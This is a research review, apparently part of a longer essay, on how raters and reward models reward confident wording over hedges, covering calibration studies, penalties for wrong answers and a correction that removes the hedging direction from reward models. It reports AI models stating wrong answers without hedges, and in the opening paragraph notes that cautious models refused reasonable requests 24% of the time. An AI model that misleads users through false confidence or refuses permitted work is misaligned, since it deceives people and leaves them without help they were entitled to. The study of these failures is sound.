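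Telling models to be assertive or cautious gives better evidence of cause and effect, and the effect was smaller. Assertive models got only slightly higher quality scores than usual, while cautious models got the lowest scores of all, so raters may dislike caution more than they like assertiveness. These scores could still exaggerate the effect of tone, because a model that pretends not to know a topic may write worse answers in other ways. The cautious models also refused reasonable requests 24% of the time, compared with 3.5% normally.

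Raters don't seem to require an assertive tone. At the same quality score, outputs from Command 52B were less assertive than those from Llama 2 13B. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, the company that makes Command, but the ratings came from crowd workers who did not see which model wrote each output.

Assertive answers also benefit because raters seem to care relatively little about factual errors, even when someone notices them. In their first experiment, on 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues compared one group's quality scores with the errors that another group had marked. Refusing a request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. A mistake in an assertive answer is less likely to be caught, and may lower the score only a little if it is.

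Raters' preferences may be unstable. In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that raters often have no settled view about the replies they compare and form one on the spot from whatever stands out. They analysed two collections of ratings and found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Their examples concern values rather than facts, and they accept that raters probably have real preferences when one reply is clearly better. They did not test confident wording, but a firm tone is the kind of feature that stands out to someone who hasn't checked the facts.

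Hosking and colleagues had some workers look for specific errors in each output before scoring it, while others only gave a score. The scores of workers who had looked for errors were more closely related to the errors in nearly every category. This may be partly because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, but it suggests that raters weigh mistakes more heavily when their task requires them to look for mistakes.

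## What preference data and reward models reward, and how far the group result explains it

When raters choose between two replies, companies keep both and label the winner. If raters favour firm wording, the winning replies should contain more strengtheners and fewer hedges than the losing ones. Zhou and colleagues checked this in four public datasets used to train one reward model. The datasets included summaries, answers to questions, and chatbot replies that raters had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

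| Wording | Share of chosen replies | Share of rejected replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Strengtheners were slightly more common in the replies raters rejected than in those they chose, and hedges were more common in rejected replies by a wider margin. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected reply, so a reply with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time and one with a strengthener about 48% (calculated from the shares).

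Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than towards certainty. Their direct comparisons only partly support this. Raters chose hedged replies 8% less often than replies with strengtheners, but they chose plain replies 9% more often than either kind, so strengtheners put raters off as much as hedges did when compared with plain replies.

The counts also don't separate right replies from wrong ones. Models' hedged answers were right less often in Zhou and colleagues' own tests, so some raters who rejected hedged replies may have been rejecting errors. One of the four datasets appears from its name to be synthetic, so its labels may not reflect people's choices.

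Zhou and colleagues also found that models trained only to predict text used more hedges than strengtheners, while models trained with a reward model did the opposite. In the GPT-3 family, an intermediate version trained on example replies but without a reward model still used more hedges. This suggests that the reversal came with the reward model, though OpenAI may have changed other things between versions.

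### Reward models that mark hedges down

The reward model trained on those datasets penalised hedges much more heavily than the raters had. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The low score for hedges matches the first Marvin experiment, in which people seldom relied on them, but the gap between plain openings and strengtheners does not, because people there relied on the two about equally.

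Developers usually train reward models so that a difference of *D* between two scores means a rater would choose the higher-scoring reply with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*D*)). The gap between plain openings and hedges is 5.89, which would mean that raters choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the datasets, they chose it only slightly more than half the time. The comparison is rough, because the replies in the datasets differed in many ways besides wording and a reply that stops at "I think it's" is an odd thing to score.

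Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a cleaner test on complete answers. They tested the same reward model and four newer ones that were among the best on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models. The questions covered school mathematics, academic subjects, reasoning and general knowledge. Each answer appeared in a direct version ("The answer is…") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…").

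An unbiased reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible replies in this order, from best to worst:

1. the right answer, stated directly
2. the right answer, hedged
3. the wrong answer, hedged
4. the wrong answer, stated directly

All five reward models tended to score the direct version of a wrong answer above the hedged version, which is the wrong order. The model that led RewardBench2 scored the hedged version higher only 0.7% of the time on mathematics and 10% of the time on reasoning questions. The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time on factual questions with plausible wrong answers.

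Hedging a right answer also made the models less likely to pick it over a wrong one, lowering their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On the mathematics questions, all five models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one 53% to 75% of the time. The oldest model's accuracy fell least, by 9.4 points, but it was already poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and so had less accuracy to lose.

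A preference for direct answers would make sense if it were stronger on questions the reward model could answer. Fein and colleagues tested this by splitting the questions according to whether the model gave the right answer the top score when nothing was hedged. The penalty for hedging was almost unrelated to whether the model could answer the question. On academic subjects, the leading model scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had not.

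A slight dislike of hedges among raters could produce a penalty this consistent. In the three-clue example, when the stock of clues favours one answer by 70% to 30%, a large group votes for that answer almost every time. A reward model similarly combines many raters' choices into one set of scores. If two replies differ only in a hedge, even a small average dislike of hedges will make the unhedged reply score higher every time. But Fein and colleagues did not examine the data behind the newer models, so the penalty may have another source.

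### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues also found a way to reduce the penalty without retraining the reward model. As a reward model reads a reply, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last step turns the final list into a score. The correction changes that list just before the last step:

1. Give the reward model the same answers in hedged and direct versions, and record the final list of numbers for each.
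2. Average the lists for the hedged versions and, separately, for the direct versions.
3. Subtract the direct average from the hedged average, and scale the result to length one. This is the hedging direction, **p**.
4. For any new reply with the list **h**, multiply **p** and **h** entry by entry and add up the products. The total measures how far the reply lies along the hedging direction.
5. Subtract that multiple of **p** from **h**, and compute the score from what is left.

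An invented model with only two numbers in its list shows the effect. Suppose hedged answers average (1, 3) and direct ones average (4, −1). Hedged minus direct is (−3, 4), which has length 5, so **p** is (−0.6, 0.8). A new answer gives (2, 4) when hedged and (5, 0) when direct. If the score is the first number minus the second, the hedged version gets −2 and the direct version gets 5. The hedged version lies 2 units along **p** and the direct version −3 units. Removing those components turns both lists into (3.2, 2.4), which scores 0.8.

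In a real model, a hedge doesn't shift every answer's list by the same amount. The correction removes the average shift, and any difference that remains can still favour one version. The remaining difference turned out to depend on whether the model could rank the answers, as these averages over the five models and four question sets show (calculated from Fein and colleagues' figures):

| How often the reward model favoured… | Before | After |
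| --- | --- | --- |
| the hedged version of a wrong answer | 17% | 60% |
| the direct version of a right answer, on questions it ranked correctly | 92% | 65% |
| the direct version of a right answer, on questions it ranked wrongly | 81% | 40% |

The corrected models were better at matching wording to what they could judge, but on questions they ranked correctly, they now scored a needlessly hedged right answer above the direct one about a third of the time. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 was 70.1% before and after the correction.

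The correction also needs tuning for each model. In a second test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each right answer and checked whether the highest-scoring label matched the reward model's ability to pick that answer. For one model, the full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but one and a half times the correction lowered it to 0.01. For the leading model, half the correction left the correlation at 0.35 and the full correction cut it to 0.13. In that model, the direction apparently carried information about correctness as well as the bias.

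Nearly all of these tests used questions with checkable answers. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with a corrected reward model, so it is unclear whether a language model trained that way would learn to hedge when it is wrong or just to hedge more overall.

### Rewarding doubt where it belongs

Developers can also try to collect better labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on generating preference data, instructs the annotator to judge whether a reply's confidence fits its correctness. A reply that expresses no uncertainty counts as confident, which is how people treated Marvin's plain statements. A reply with mistakes gets credit for saying precisely where it may be wrong. But an annotator who can't tell whether the reply is correct can't apply this standard, and may judge by tone instead.

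When a computer can check the answers, training doesn't need a rater's opinion. The usual method gives a model 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a guess never does worse than "I don't know". Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, subtract λ points for a wrong answer and give nothing for "I don't know". Answering then pays only if the chance of being right is above

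λ/(1 + λ).

This is the threshold for relying on an answer without looking it up, *b*/(*a* + *b*), with *a* = 1 and *b* = λ. It is 50% at λ = 1 and about 91% at λ = 10.

Telling an already trained model about the penalty had little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and still got more than 10% wrong.

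Training with the penalty worked much better. On hard competition mathematics, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 cut a small model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. Right answers fell from about 89% to about 63%, so the model lost roughly three right answers for each wrong one it avoided. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, and a bad one if wrong answers carry no penalty. A penalty of 1 halved the errors and lost only about one right answer in a hundred. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made a model abstain every time.

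These gains came in mathematics, logic puzzles and multiple-choice medical questions, where answers are easiest to verify. Groups likewise depend least on their members' confidence when someone can prove the answer.

### Whether models' confidence tracks correctness

Favouring unhedged answers does less harm if models hedge mainly when they are wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five models 142 factual questions and coded the hedges they used unprompted. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedging was associated with error. But the models seldom hedged, and 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The chance that a wrong answer sounded less certain than a right one was only 56%, counting ties as half, and 50% would mean that wording gave no indication of which answer was right.

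Sadi and colleagues also removed a crucial detail from each question. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions, but they hedged wrong answers about as rarely as they had for the complete questions. The models would probably hedge more often in ordinary use, because the researchers instructed them to answer "accurately and concisely".

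Asking a model for its confidence doesn't solve the problem. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, the models saw their answers again and chose between showing them to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning at length first, the ratings predicted this choice much better than whether the answer was right. The probability that a model assigned to its answer was a better guide to correctness, scoring between 62% and 80% on a measure where chance is 50%, compared with between 53% and 65% for the stated ratings.

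The ratings might predict the choice simply because models withhold any answer they have rated low. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the model's probabilities explained. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it was barely better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right.

This resembles Koriat's finding that people's confidence reflects how likely they are to give the same answer again and only indirectly whether it is true. The parallel is loose because Koriat's account depends on clues that people share. Kumaran compared each model only with its own later decisions and did not test whether models are surer of answers that most people would give, as the consensuality principle would predict.

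Developers can lower a model's stated confidence directly. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated confidence ratings in two small models to a few components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Adjusting ten of them in one model cut the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 49 points to 11 on one set of questions. But a model can close such a gap by lowering every rating equally. Like Ruth, who said 70% every time, it would then be well calibrated, but its ratings still wouldn't show which answers were wrong.

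### How a rater differs from a group member

A rater who can't check two replies and picks the firmer one acts much like a pair that takes its surer member's answer. Both choices are often sensible because confidence tends to go with accuracy. In Sadi and colleagues' study, for example, the hedged answers were wrong more often.

Koriat's pair members each had an answer and some clues of their own. A rater may have neither, and is more like the people in the weight experiments who never learned whether their adviser was right. A rater's own belief can outweigh an answer's wording. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably reject "Canberra" however firmly a model states it. If raters shared that belief, it could lead them to prefer the wrong answer even if confidence had no effect. Preference datasets don't separate the effect of shared belief from that of tone.

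Slating also used rescaled confidence, so someone who always sounded sure gained no advantage, but raters have no such correction. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right. Its calibration is perfect, but it words every answer as "The answer is X", so the reader can't tell that any of them is doubtful.

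The largest difference is that raters' choices change how the model speaks. Koriat's students had already rated their confidence when he combined their answers, so his rule could not make them surer. Training shifts a model's wording towards whatever wins comparisons, even if this adds no knowledge. If the model ends up stating everything firmly, its wording no longer provides even the weak information that made raters' preference reasonable. Human speakers risk their reputation when they sound sure and are wrong, but training penalises a firm mistake only if the rater catches it.

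A stylised case shows how strong this pressure could be. A rater compares a firm and a hedged version of the same answer, which is right with probability *p*. If it is wrong, the rater notices with probability *d*. The rater chooses the hedged version after noticing an error and the firm version otherwise, so the hedged version wins a share

(1 − *p*) × *d*

of comparisons. If the answer is right 30% of the time and the rater catches half of the errors, hedging wins 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, even though the answer is usually wrong.

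| Chance that the answer is right | Rater catches 10% of errors | Rater catches 50% | Rater catches all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 7% | 35% | 70% |
| 60% | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A rater who catches every error rewards hedging more than half the time exactly when the answer is more likely wrong than right. A rater who catches half the errors or fewer never rewards hedging more than half the time, even when the answer is certain to be wrong. Raters may well miss many errors, since Hosking and colleagues concluded that crowd workers had difficulty judging specific errors separately from a reply's overall quality.

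Real raters are less extreme than the rater in this case. Hedged replies won about 47% of the comparisons in Zhou and colleagues' datasets, probably because most pairs differed in ways that mattered more than a hedge. The datasets also only weakly support the case's assumption that the rater always prefers the firm version of an answer that seems fine.

Some published claims go further than this evidence. DeVilling writes that raters who must choose between an accurate hedged reply and a confident, slightly wrong one often choose the wrong one. He reports no new data and cites a 2020 paper on training models to summarise. Zhou and colleagues' counts can't establish the claim, because they don't record which replies were right. Fein and colleagues compared confident errors with hedged right answers, but used reward models, not people, to score them. The most direct test would show human raters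 the same four versions of each answer, with and without time to check the facts.
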